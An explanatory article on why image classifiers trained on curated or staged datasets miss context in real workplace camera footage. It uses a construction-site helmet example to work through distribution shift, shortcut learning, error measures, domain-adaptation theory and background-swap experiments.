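# Context-blindness in image classifiers trained on curated datasets, and how they perform on real footage from workplaces

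## What curated image datasets contain, and what context means

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image, or a person or object in it, to one of a set of categories. Some employers connect such models to cameras on building sites, in factories and on farms to detect missing helmets, faulty parts or falls. On a building site, a worker without a helmet is breaking a rule when standing under a crane that is lifting a load, but not when eating lunch in the canteen, even though the worker's head looks the same in both images.

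US law makes roughly the same distinction. *Head protection*, the construction rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires helmets where there is a possible danger of head injury. In a letter about the rule, OSHA (1977) added that construction workers do not have to wear hard hats at all times. A camera system can easily miss this distinction. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (2026) describes a design in which a confirmed bare head triggers an alert module, which might use factors such as the severity of the incident and the time since detection. Severity could account for location, but only if somebody defines it that way. The same problem arises in writing labelling rules. The rules in *General Hazard Detection* (2026), which cover roads and building sites, count a worker in a helmet as compliant, but make an exception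 for firefighters and mark a worker whose head is out of view as "Not Applicable".

A situation is the set of circumstances that decide which label is right, such as where a person stands or what happened just before. A model is context-blind when it has not learned which circumstances matter and so gives the same answer to situations that call for different ones. One suspected cause is training on a curated dataset, a collection of images that people chose, staged or cleaned so that each shows its category clearly.

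### How the models work

To build a classifier, developers collect images and label each one. They then train a neural network, which turns an image's pixel values into a score for every category. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the scores are arbitrary. During training, software feeds the network a batch of images, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The labels don't show which pixels belong to the object, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the error, whether or not the pattern is part of the object.

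Developers usually test a model on images held back from the same collection and count how often it classifies them correctly. A good result means the model classifies new images of the same kind well, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will do so for images from another source.

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and names the object. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly competition that included both classification and detection. In the classification task, each photograph had one correct label out of 1,000, while the detection task required entrants to box every instance of 200 categories, including small and half-hidden ones. Workplace systems often use a detector to find people and then a classifier to judge a cropped picture of each person, which includes the person's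 head but may well leave out a nearby crane.

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text, so a user can make one classify an image by asking it a question. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking: an open question whose answer software matches to the nearest category name, a multiple-choice question, and a prompt listing all 1,000 categories. The models scored highest on multiple choice. On the original labels of ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the competition, GPT-4o (a model from 2024) reached 76.4% and the best purpose-trained classifier 90.1%. On corrected labels for the same images, the figures were 82.4% and 90.0%, so bad labels accounted for a fair part of the gap. Stronger vision-language models have appeared since. The main attraction of vision-language models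 for the canteen problem is that a site manager can write the rule about head injury into the question.

### How people make curated images

ImageNet shows how the largest curated datasets are made. Its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and searched for each noun and its synonyms on several image search engines in several languages. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators saw a description of the category beside a grid of candidate pictures, and a picture entered the dataset only with a "convincing majority" of votes. Russakovsky and colleagues manually checked 1,500 competition images and found only five annotation errors. But when Kisel and colleagues later had annotators list every ImageNet category present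 in 31,250 of the images, about 38% contained more than one, although each image had a single official label.

The organisers told annotators to accept objects that were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, but the filter removed a picture if people could not agree that the object was there. People presumably disagree most about blurred or distant objects. In the competition's localisation images, where annotators had drawn boxes around the labelled object, the average object fills 35.8% of the picture, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller benchmark.

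Studio and catalogue pictures are even more controlled. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) mentions COIL-100, a set of a hundred household objects on a black background. It also reports that almost all the mugs returned by an image search for "mug" had the handle on the right, because search results reflect photographers' habits.

Faults and accidents are too rare to collect this way. For pictures of defective products, researchers often scratch or dent undamaged parts in a laboratory and photograph them. For pictures of accidents, they ask volunteers to act them out, for instance by falling onto a mat. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) gives a similar example from facial expression recognition, where spontaneous expressions fall outside benchmarks that consist mainly of posed ones.

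In all these methods, somebody chooses the label before getting the picture, by typing a search word, scratching a part or telling a volunteer to fall. Workplace footage has no label when the camera records it, and often nobody ever adds one.

### What a work camera records

Operational footage is whatever cameras record during ordinary work, without selection for clarity. A fixed camera usually hangs high and covers a wide area. *AVA-VLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of building-site monitoring, points out that a distant worker in such a view may be too small for a model to tell whether the worker has the required equipment, while sky, ground and empty areas take up much of the frame.

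A worker who appears 100 pixels tall and 40 wide in a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 fills about 0.2% of the picture. If software then shrinks the whole frame to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, a head that was 14 pixels across ends up about three pixels high and less than two wide. That is too little detail for a classifier to detect a helmet, however much it is trained.

Body-worn cameras swing with the wearer, so their footage blurs when the wearer turns, and a sleeve or half a machine can fill the frame. Both kinds of camera record for hours in which nothing relevant happens. Kim and colleagues note that even in datasets built for site monitoring, violations are often much rarer than harmless cases, and that a model trained on such data may become biased towards the more common label and classify unclear violations as harmless.

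### Two failures under one word

Writers use "context" for two opposite problems. One is a model's reliance on surroundings that should not matter. Surroundings are everything in the image apart from the object to be classified: background, other objects, lighting and viewpoint. Torralba and Efros asked how to make sure that a boat classifier responds to the boat when every photograph of a boat also contains water. Groh gives the example of a cow on a sandy beach, which a model may mistake for a camel because its training images rarely show cows on sand. Water and sand are shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training images but not when the model is used.

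The other problem is the canteen. Here the answer ought to change and does not, because the model has no grip on the situation.

The same model can be misled by irrelevant background and also miss context that matters. A helmet classifier trained on sunny publicity photographs might miss a bare head in snow, because no training image showed the two together, and still flag every worker who takes off a helmet for lunch. Fixing the first fault can make the second worse. If developers train the model to disregard everything behind the worker, snow no longer affects its output, but neither does a crane that indicates a helmet is needed. The background is a distraction when detecting bare heads but evidence when detecting violations, so developers have to know which of the two the system is meant to detect.

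Sometimes the image doesn't contain the evidence needed to label it. A tight crop of a head under a crane can match a crop of a head in the canteen pixel for pixel. A classifier that receives only the crop can't label both correctly, however well it was trained. It would also need the wider view, the earlier frames, or a map of where helmets are compulsory.

### Distribution shift

Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it classifies in use. A shift exists when P(x, y), the frequency of each pairing of image x with correct label y, differs between training and use. Groh sets out the standard forms of shift.

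In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. This happens when a classifier trained on site camera footage from July is used on a foggy December afternoon, because fog changes how a helmet looks but not its correct label.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how common each label is. For example, developers might train a model on images in which half the people are bareheaded, then install it on a site where one in a hundred is. In the usual definition, P(y) changes while P(x | y), how each category looks, stays fixed, so P(y | x) generally changes too. An ambiguous dark blob on a head is reasonably likely to be hair when half the heads are bare, but is much more likely to be a dark helmet when almost everyone wears one. Groh instead gives the formula with P(y | x) fixed.

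Concept shift is a change in what the label means, so P(y | x) changes while the images stay the same. For example, if a site manager extends the helmet rule to the car park, pictures of people there without helmets now show violations, though they didn't before.

Groh argues that most real cases involve several changes at once. The type of shift also depends on what the model receives as input. If a camera moves from the crane to the canteen, a model that gets the whole scene has new inputs under an unchanged rule, which is covariate shift, while a model that gets only cut-out heads has familiar inputs with new correct answers, which is concept shift. Groh prefers the term "context shift" for changes in how people create, collect and select the data, and treats the statistical forms as its symptoms. Even small changes of that kind can reduce accuracy. When researchers rebuilt the test sets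 of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another benchmark, following the original procedures closely, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% across the models they tried.

### Measures of error

Suppose a helmet system judges 1,000 people, 50 of whom are breaking the rule.

| | Breaking the rule | Not breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the model finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Accuracy is 89.5%, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 95%.

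The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). For the model in the table, it is 43%. The score depends heavily on how common violators are in the test set. If the same model were tested on 500 violators and 500 others, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, precision would rise to 89% and F1 to 84%. A balanced test set can therefore make a system look about twice as good as it will be on site. F1 is most useful for comparing models on the same images. For example, Kim and colleagues raised it from 16.0 to 63.6 (out of 100) on distant violations of equipment rules by letting the model request an enlarged crop.

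All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50%. Because AUROC does not depend on how common violations are, it is easy to compare across test sets but is a poor guide to how many false alarms a supervisor will get. Average precision, which older object-recognition studies tend to use, summarises precision over the whole range of sensitivity.

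### Telling datasets apart

The systematic study of these problems goes back to Torralba and Efros, who trained a simple classifier to name which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. With cut-outs of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, while ImageNet tended to show racing cars. Torralba and Efros also tested models that had to find the images containing a car. Across six datasets, the models' average precision fell from a mean of 53.4% on their own dataset to 27.5% on the others. Models trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, but a person classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on other datasets than on ImageNet itself, because some of the other test sets were easier.

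They also analyzed errors caused by the negative set, the images that stand for "everything else", and this problem bears directly on the canteen. When they kept a dataset's own cars but drew the negative examples from all six datasets, average precision for car detection on SUN09, one of the six, dropped from 67.6% to 53.8%. A helmet dataset has the same gap if it contains no images of people who are bareheaded where that is safe.

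Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with three much larger web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, whose makers had aimed for variety. A modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers who tried it averaged 45.4%. The clues they reported for DataComp included catalogue-style features such as white backgrounds, single items and product displays.

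Researchers disagree about what the network picked up. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the accuracy to traces of each image's original resolution, which survive resizing. They fed meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, to three trained networks, which assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. When they sorted the real images by content alone, without using the source labels, the groups matched the sources only 46.95% of the time. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had found stronger evidence of differences in content. Object outlines alone were enough to identify the source with 73.2% accuracy, and one-sentence written captions with 63.8%. Resolution can hardly explain the caption result, since captions contain no pixels. The sorting method detects a difference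 between collections only if it is among the main ways the images vary, so the 46.95% figure probably understates the difference in content. Most likely, the collections differ in both resolution and content, and the 84.7% figure overstates the difference in content.

A network's ability to name an image's source also shows only that the collections differ, and those differences may be harmless. Liu and He therefore repeated the transfer test too, using six collections. The collections had no labels in common, so the researchers trained networks to recognise altered versions of the same image, a task that needs no labels, and compared the errors. On every collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest error. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average error.

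## Why staged photographs leave context unlearned

If every photograph in a helmet dataset comes from the same work zone, a classifier cannot learn from the dataset that a bare head is harmless in the canteen. Adding more photographs from that work zone does not help.

### Three kinds of training set

The object being judged, o, and its circumstances, c, together determine the correct label y, so y = f(o, c) for some rule f. Here, o is a head with or without a helmet, and c is the place. Nobody knows how to write f as arithmetic on pixels, so developers train a network on labelled images instead.

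Suppose each image shows a person who is either helmeted or bareheaded, in either a work zone or a canteen. A rule assigns one of two labels to each of the four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Each combination that appears in the training images, correctly labelled, halves the number of rules that fit.

If all the photographs come from the work zone, the data contain only two combinations of headwear and location, and four rules fit them perfectly. The four rules give the same results in the work zone, but in the canteen one flags bare heads, one flags helmets, one flags everybody and one flags nobody.

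If the setting (c) varies in step with the label (y), a classifier can predict the label equally well from the worker's head or from the background. This happens when developers photograph compliant workers on site and violators in a studio.

If c varies freely, so that all four combinations appear, f is the only rule that fits.

Held-out images cannot show which rule a model learned from either of the two poorer training sets, because they come from the same collection and contain the same combinations. Rules that agree on every combination in a collection get the same score on any test drawn from it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary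 choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters. In image recognition, medical imaging and language processing, models with matching held-out scores behaved differently on stress tests, each of which probes one specific behaviour.

Real scenes vary in far more than two circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether it is raining or whether a crane is lifting a load, make 1,024 combinations for each kind of head. No staged collection covers them all, so every classifier depends on some assumption about the combinations missing from its training images.

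### The helmet example in numbers

Suppose developers train a classifier on 1,000 photographs of workers on site, 500 with helmets, labelled "compliant", and 500 without, labelled "violation". A rule that flags anyone without a helmet would classify all 1,000 correctly, and so would a rule that flags people without helmets only when they are inside the work zone.

The employer then connects the system to cameras that also cover the canteen. They record 10,000 sightings: 6,000 people helmeted on site, 200 bareheaded on site and 3,800 bareheaded in the canteen. The work-zone rule raises 200 alarms, all correct. The bare-head rule also catches all 200 violations, but it raises 4,000 alarms, so its precision is 5% and a supervisor has to check an average of 20 alarms to find each violation.

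Suppose the developers took the violation photographs in a studio, perhaps because the site would not let volunteers walk around without helmets. The bare-head rule still fits the training data, but so does a rule that flags any studio backdrop. Workplace cameras never record a studio backdrop, so this rule raises no alarms. It correctly classifies the 9,800 people who are complying and misses all 200 violators, which makes it 98% accurate with a sensitivity of zero. A rule that flags every background except the site also fits the training data, but in use it raises 3,800 alarms, all of them false.

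| Rule for raising an alarm | Training accuracy, all photographs on site | Training accuracy, violations in studio | Alarms in use | Correct alarms | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare head | 100% | 100% | 4,000 | 200 | 62% |
| Bare head in the work zone | 100% | 50% | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Studio backdrop | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Any background except the site | 50% | 100% | 3,800 | 0 | 60% |

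The work-zone rule is the only one that works in deployment, yet it scores 50% on the studio set. A bareheaded volunteer in a studio is not in a work zone, so the label "violation" is correct only if the studio is treated as a building site. Training on such pictures steers the network away from the correct rule. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of conflict a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

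A few photographs of the missing combination may not be enough. If the developers add ten canteen photographs, labelled "compliant", to the 1,000 taken on site, the bare-head rule is still right for 99% of the images. A network that has learned that rule therefore has very little error left to correct.

### Why training tends to settle on the easier rule

When several rules fit the training images, what a classifier learns depends on which rule the training procedure reaches first. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predicted the label. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell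 to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

Location was a shortcut in the star task, an example of what Geirhos and colleagues call shortcut learning. They say the feature a network uses depends on its architecture, the training data, the loss function (the formula for the error) and the method of adjusting the parameters. Architecture alone can rule out a shortcut. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used location in the star task.

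Whatever the network learns first weakens the training signal for other features. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the adjustment from each image is proportional to p − y, where p is the probability the network assigns to "violation" and y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. At the start p is about 0.5, so p and y differ by about 0.5. A plain backdrop that fills most of the frame is probably quicker to learn than a helmet, which is small and changes shape with the angle of view. Once the backdrop alone has raised p to 0.99 on the studio pictures of violations, the difference is 0.01, and any push towards using the head as well is about fifty times weaker.

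Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied how strong this preference can be. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes with it. In their theoretical example, each input is a list of d numbers, and the sign of the first gives the label. The second number also gives the label, but reading it takes two cut-offs, because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. The remaining numbers are noise. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained in the standard way, ends up with weights on the first number roughly √d times as large as those on the second. For lists of 10,000 numbers, that is a factor of about 100.

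Larger networks trained on composite images behaved the same way. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the vehicle photographs at random had no effect on their output, although one of these networks reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each of the complex ones always did. The networks still used the simple feature and got about 5% of the test cases wrong. Combining several independently trained networks did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which adds deliberately distorted examples.

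These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues offer their wider conclusion as a conjecture. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the reliance on part-artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a "feature", and rigorously defines the term only for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias is therefore a plausible explanation of unknown strength for workplace photographs. In both versions of the helmet example, it would favour the simpler rule, which is about the backdrop rather than heads in one version and about heads alone rather than heads and places in the other.

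### Why reweighting cannot supply a missing combination

Importance weighting is a standard correction for distribution shift. Developers multiply each training example's contribution to the error by w = p_use / p_train, the frequency of such examples in use divided by their frequency in training. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted training error equals the true error in use if everything that occurs in use also occurs in training. If something that occurs in use is missing from training, the weighted error is always too low, for any classifier.

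In the helmet example, where the training set is photographed entirely on site, helmeted workers make up 50% of the training images and 60% of the sightings, so their weight is 1.2. Bareheaded workers on site make up 50% of the training images and 2% of the sightings, so their weight is 0.04. Bareheaded people in the canteen make up 38% of the sightings but none of the training images. Their weight would be 0.38 divided by zero, and the set has no photographs of them to apply it to. The bare-head rule therefore has a weighted error of 0%, while its true error is 38%.

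Weighting photographs by how often similar pictures occur in use makes matters worse with the studio set. The violation photographs were all taken in the studio, and studio pictures never occur in use, so they all get a weight of zero. The remaining photographs show only compliant workers, and a classifier that never raises an alarm fits them perfectly.

Ten canteen photographs would make up about 1% of the training set. With a weight of about 38 each, they would raise the weighted error of the bare-head rule to the correct 38%. The network could still memorise the ten pictures instead of learning what a canteen looks like. Fang and colleagues propose splitting a small labelled sample from the place of use into cases that resemble the training data and cases that do not. They use the familiar cases to set the weights and add the unfamiliar ones directly to the training data. The method works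 only if someone has collected and labelled the unfamiliar cases.

### A limit on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a general upper limit on how badly a classifier can do on data from a new source. For any rule h in a set of rules H, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

S is the source of the training images, and T is the target, the images the model is used on. H is the set of all rules the model could in principle learn.

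ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the rule's error rates on the two. For the bare-head rule trained on site photographs, ε_S is zero.

d(S, T) measures how differently the two sources look to rules in H. Take any two rules and find how often they disagree on training images and how often they disagree in use. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair in H produces. The bare-head and work-zone rules never disagree on the training photographs and disagree on 38% of the sightings, so ½d is at least 38%.

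λ is the lowest combined error, ε_S plus ε_T, that any single rule in H achieves. The work-zone rule makes no mistakes on either source, so λ is zero.

If H contained only those two rules, the limit for the bare-head rule would be 0 + 38% + 0, which is exactly its true error. Larger sets of rules loosen the limit. For example, adding a rule that never raises an alarm increases the limit to 48%, because that rule disagrees with the work-zone rule on 50% of the training images but only 2% of the sightings. The bare-head rule's true error is still 38%.

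The terms also distinguish two causes of failure. For a model that receives only a crop of the head, the best available rule is the bare-head rule. Its combined error is 38%, so λ is 38% instead of zero. When λ is large, no rule available to the model works on both sources.

Developers have to estimate d from samples, so the full theorem adds a term, 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m], where m is the number of unlabelled images from each source and 1 − δ is the probability that the limit holds. The v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart, much as Torralba and Efros did with their dataset-naming game. If the classifier separates them perfectly, the estimate of ½d reaches its maximum of 1 and the limit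 allows any error rate. Modern networks separate image collections so easily that the limit is probably too loose to predict a real system's error, and it is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can guarantee success using only unlabelled footage from the site without strong assumptions. It is not enough that the labelling rule stays the same and the two sources look similar, or that the labelling rule stays the same and some classifier available to the learner does well on both. One of the paper's examples places the training points and the points in use alternately along a line, very close together, with opposite labels. The labelling rule is technically unchanged, since no point belongs to both groups, and the two groups are almost indistinguishable in position, yet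 a classifier that is perfect on one is wrong about nearly all of the other. The paper also describes pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting the training examples greatly helps in one and does serious harm in the other. Someone therefore has to label some images from the place of use, or know enough about it to justify an assumption.

### How the missing combinations come about

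The theory compares two existing collections of images. Groh, who calls the differences between them "context shift", asks why they arise. People building a helmet dataset don't think to photograph workers at lunch, and they choose what to photograph before there are any statistics to compare.

Groh names three drivers of context shift. Sample selection bias occurs when a dataset omits some group or setting, such as a workplace canteen. Non-stationarity is change over time, as when a dataset of mobile phones predates smartphones. Adversarial perturbations are deliberate changes to an image that mislead a model without changing the image's meaning for people.

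Groh's evidence comes from tasks where benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in use. One network for recognising facial expressions scored between 48.6% and 94.8% on seven benchmarks, and Groh sees no clear way to infer from that range how well it would do on real faces. The largest benchmark for detecting deepfakes, which are videos altered to impersonate someone, consists of ten-second clips of unknown actors in nondescript places. When Groh and colleagues gave the benchmark's leading model deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, it estimated the probability that they were fake at 2% and 8%. Groh concedes that two videos are only anecdotal evidence.

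Groh recommends that developers ask people who know the work which circumstances are likely to matter, keep testing on newly collected data, and state where a model has not been tested. A site foreman would probably think of the canteen in minutes, but no analysis of the 1,000 training photographs would reveal it. The approach still depends on someone thinking of the right circumstance, and it gives no estimate of how many others everyone has missed.

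### Whether broad pretraining fills the gaps

The argument so far assumes that the network is trained only on the staged photographs. Developers now usually start with a network already trained on millions or billions of images, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own pictures. The earlier images surely include canteens and bareheaded people, so they might supply the missing combinations.

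Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) examined this possibility in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, first in a simple linear model. They proved that the final weights are the sum of two parts. The first part depends only on the fine-tuning data and determines how the model treats inputs within the range of variation in those data. The second part comes from the starting weights and affects only inputs outside that range. Pretraining can therefore change how the model treats something new, such as a canteen, but cannot undo a misleading pattern that the fine-tuning data fully determine. The proof assumes that no rule fits the data perfectly, so it does not strictly cover the helmet example.

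Their experiments with larger networks supported this. They compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch that were equally accurate on ordinary test images. Pretraining helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had tints absent from the training images. It barely helped when a tint matched the label in training but not in testing.

Pretraining can give a network features that distinguish a canteen from a work zone, but whether a bare head in the canteen counts as a violation depends on the employer's rule, which is not in the pictures. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly concludes that, for underspecified tasks in general, reliable learning needs extra information specific to the task. A vision-language model given the rule in its prompt must still recognise the head and the place correctly when they appear in an unusual combination.

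Pretrained models recognise new combinations of properties better than models trained from scratch, but not reliably. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks on some pairings of properties, such as shape and colour, and tested them on pairings they had left out. Accuracy was close to 100% on familiar pairings and fell by 60 to 80% on new ones, even with four times as many images of the familiar pairings. Adding more pairings helped, and once training covered more than three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. They also found that many combinations of common adjectives and nouns, such as "melted apple", appear rarely or never in LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million captioned images. On unseen pairings, well-known pretrained models did better than networks trained from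 scratch, but they too improved as the training pairings became more varied.

Making the pretrained model bigger does not reliably help either. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to written labels. One of their tests, UrbanCars, uses composite pictures of a city car or a country car, with a background and a second object that each either match the car or don't. The score is accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations. Across the models, size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

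The training data mattered more. Models trained on one filtered web collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for a slightly larger unfiltered one, although these averages mix different network designs. Sarridis and colleagues call the filtered collections "curated", but they are very different from photographs staged in a studio, because the filtering only removes images that do not match their captions and leaves billions of varied pictures. Their largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems, but larger models still have the underlying problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) says that an important reason such models still report objects that are not in the picture is that objects often appear with particular backgrounds.

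### What the theory leaves open

A classifier that fits the same 1,000 site photographs could make no errors in use or be wrong 38% of the time, so the photographs alone don't determine how much accuracy a real system loses. The loss also depends on how often the missing combinations occur. If the cameras recorded 38 people in the canteen instead of 3,800, the bare-head rule would raise 238 alarms, 200 of them correct. Its precision would be 84% instead of 5%, which few supervisors would complain about.

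Researchers can test which rule a network has learned by changing the background behind an object and checking whether the output changes. To find out how often the combinations missing from staged photographs occur, they need footage from the workplace, with labels that account for where the helmet rule applies.

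## Experiments that change the surroundings and keep the object

If researchers show a classifier the same helmet on two different backgrounds and the output changes, the background caused the change. Comparing two ordinary photo collections can't isolate the effect of the background, because the objects, cameras and lighting also differ.

Researchers change an object's surroundings in two ways. They can cut the object out of one photograph and paste it into another, which keeps its pixels nearly identical but may leave visible edges and mismatched lighting. They can also ask people to photograph real objects in prescribed places. Those pictures look natural, but researchers have less control over them, since moving a chair from a kitchen to a bathroom also changes the light that falls on it.

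In nearly all these experiments, the correct label stays the same, because a dog on a different background is still a dog. They measure how much classifiers rely on surroundings that should not matter. None of them directly tests the canteen problem, where the correct label changes with the place.

### Cut-outs on new backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and cut out the objects. They pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class and onto one from a randomly chosen class. Both versions have pasted edges, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the change of background. This difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on the nine classes.

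The same-class version was an important control. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 96.2% of the untouched pictures correctly after training on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The cutting and pasting, together with the loss of the original background, lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and random backgrounds lowered it by only another six. Without the control, the whole 20-point drop would have seemed to come from the background's class.

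Backgrounds alone also carry a lot of information. Xiao and colleagues trained models on pictures with the objects removed, and these models were right about 40% to 50% of the time on ordinary test pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of a large number of backgrounds led a classifier to predict the background's class instead of the object's, though this is a worst-case figure. The most misleading insect background fooled the model on 52% of non-insect objects, but few backgrounds came close to that.

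A model trained on images that paired objects with random backgrounds was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a model trained on the original photographs. It was less accurate on unaltered photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

More accurate models generally lost less accuracy when the background changed. Among the five models trained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate lost 13.6 points and the most accurate lost 7.8.

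### Photographs taken to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people on Mechanical Turk to photograph household objects in their own homes. For each picture, software randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, then drew a box on the phone's screen to show how to position the object. This removes the usual link between objects and rooms, so a teapot is as likely to appear in a bathroom as in a kitchen. The team received 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000. Many of the rejected photographs were of screens, taken by workers who did not have the object.

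Six leading models from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, performed 40% to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same categories, although most of the objects were centred and unobstructed. The drop combines the effects of room, rotation and viewpoint, and Barbu and colleagues report that each lowered performance. Fine-tuning the models on some ObjectNet pictures helped only a little, so an unfamiliar style of photography is unlikely to be the main cause.

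The drop is a poor guide to current models, which are usually trained on far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. Pretraining helped with upside-down pictures in experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, and unusual rotations are a similar change, so the gap has probably narrowed. ObjectNet results are also weak evidence about worksites, because the dataset leaves out people and anything too large, dangerous or firmly fixed for a volunteer to move.

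People cope with changed pictures much better than the older classifiers did. In *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) altered pictures of ten kinds of tool in 17 ways. None of the alterations seriously impaired human recognition, but almost all of them hurt the performance of nearly every one of six popular classifiers, often badly. When people predicted how well the classifiers would do, their predictions resembled human errors more than the classifiers' errors. A supervisor who finds a picture easy to recognize may therefore have little idea whether the software will get it right.

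In *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020), Jacquot, Ying and Kreiman reversed the usual design by keeping the surroundings and changing the detail that decides the label. For each photograph of someone drinking from a cup, they took another of the same person holding the same cup in the same place without drinking. They made similar pairs for reading, which depends on the direction of gaze, and for sitting, which depends on posture. Distinguishing a resting worker from a fallen one in camera footage is a similar problem.

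| Activity | Best model | People, after viewing the picture for 0.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 61.7% | 90.3% |
| Reading | 62.8% | 90.7% |
| Sitting | 76.8% | 94.1% |

Photographs from the web were much easier to classify than the team's own paired photographs. Before the team removed any easy pictures, a simple classifier scored between 68% and 86% on the web photographs and between 48% and 63% on the paired ones, where guessing would give 50%. The web photographs contained accidental clues. Babies appeared only among the people drinking, and people sitting down were more often indoors.

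The comparison with people is somewhat biased against the models. Jacquot and colleagues kept a picture only if three people agreed on its label, which removed pictures that people find ambiguous. They then discarded pictures that AlexNet, a 2012 network, classified easily, which probably made the remaining ones harder for related networks too. Some of the gap between people and models comes from this selection. All the models date from before mid-2020.

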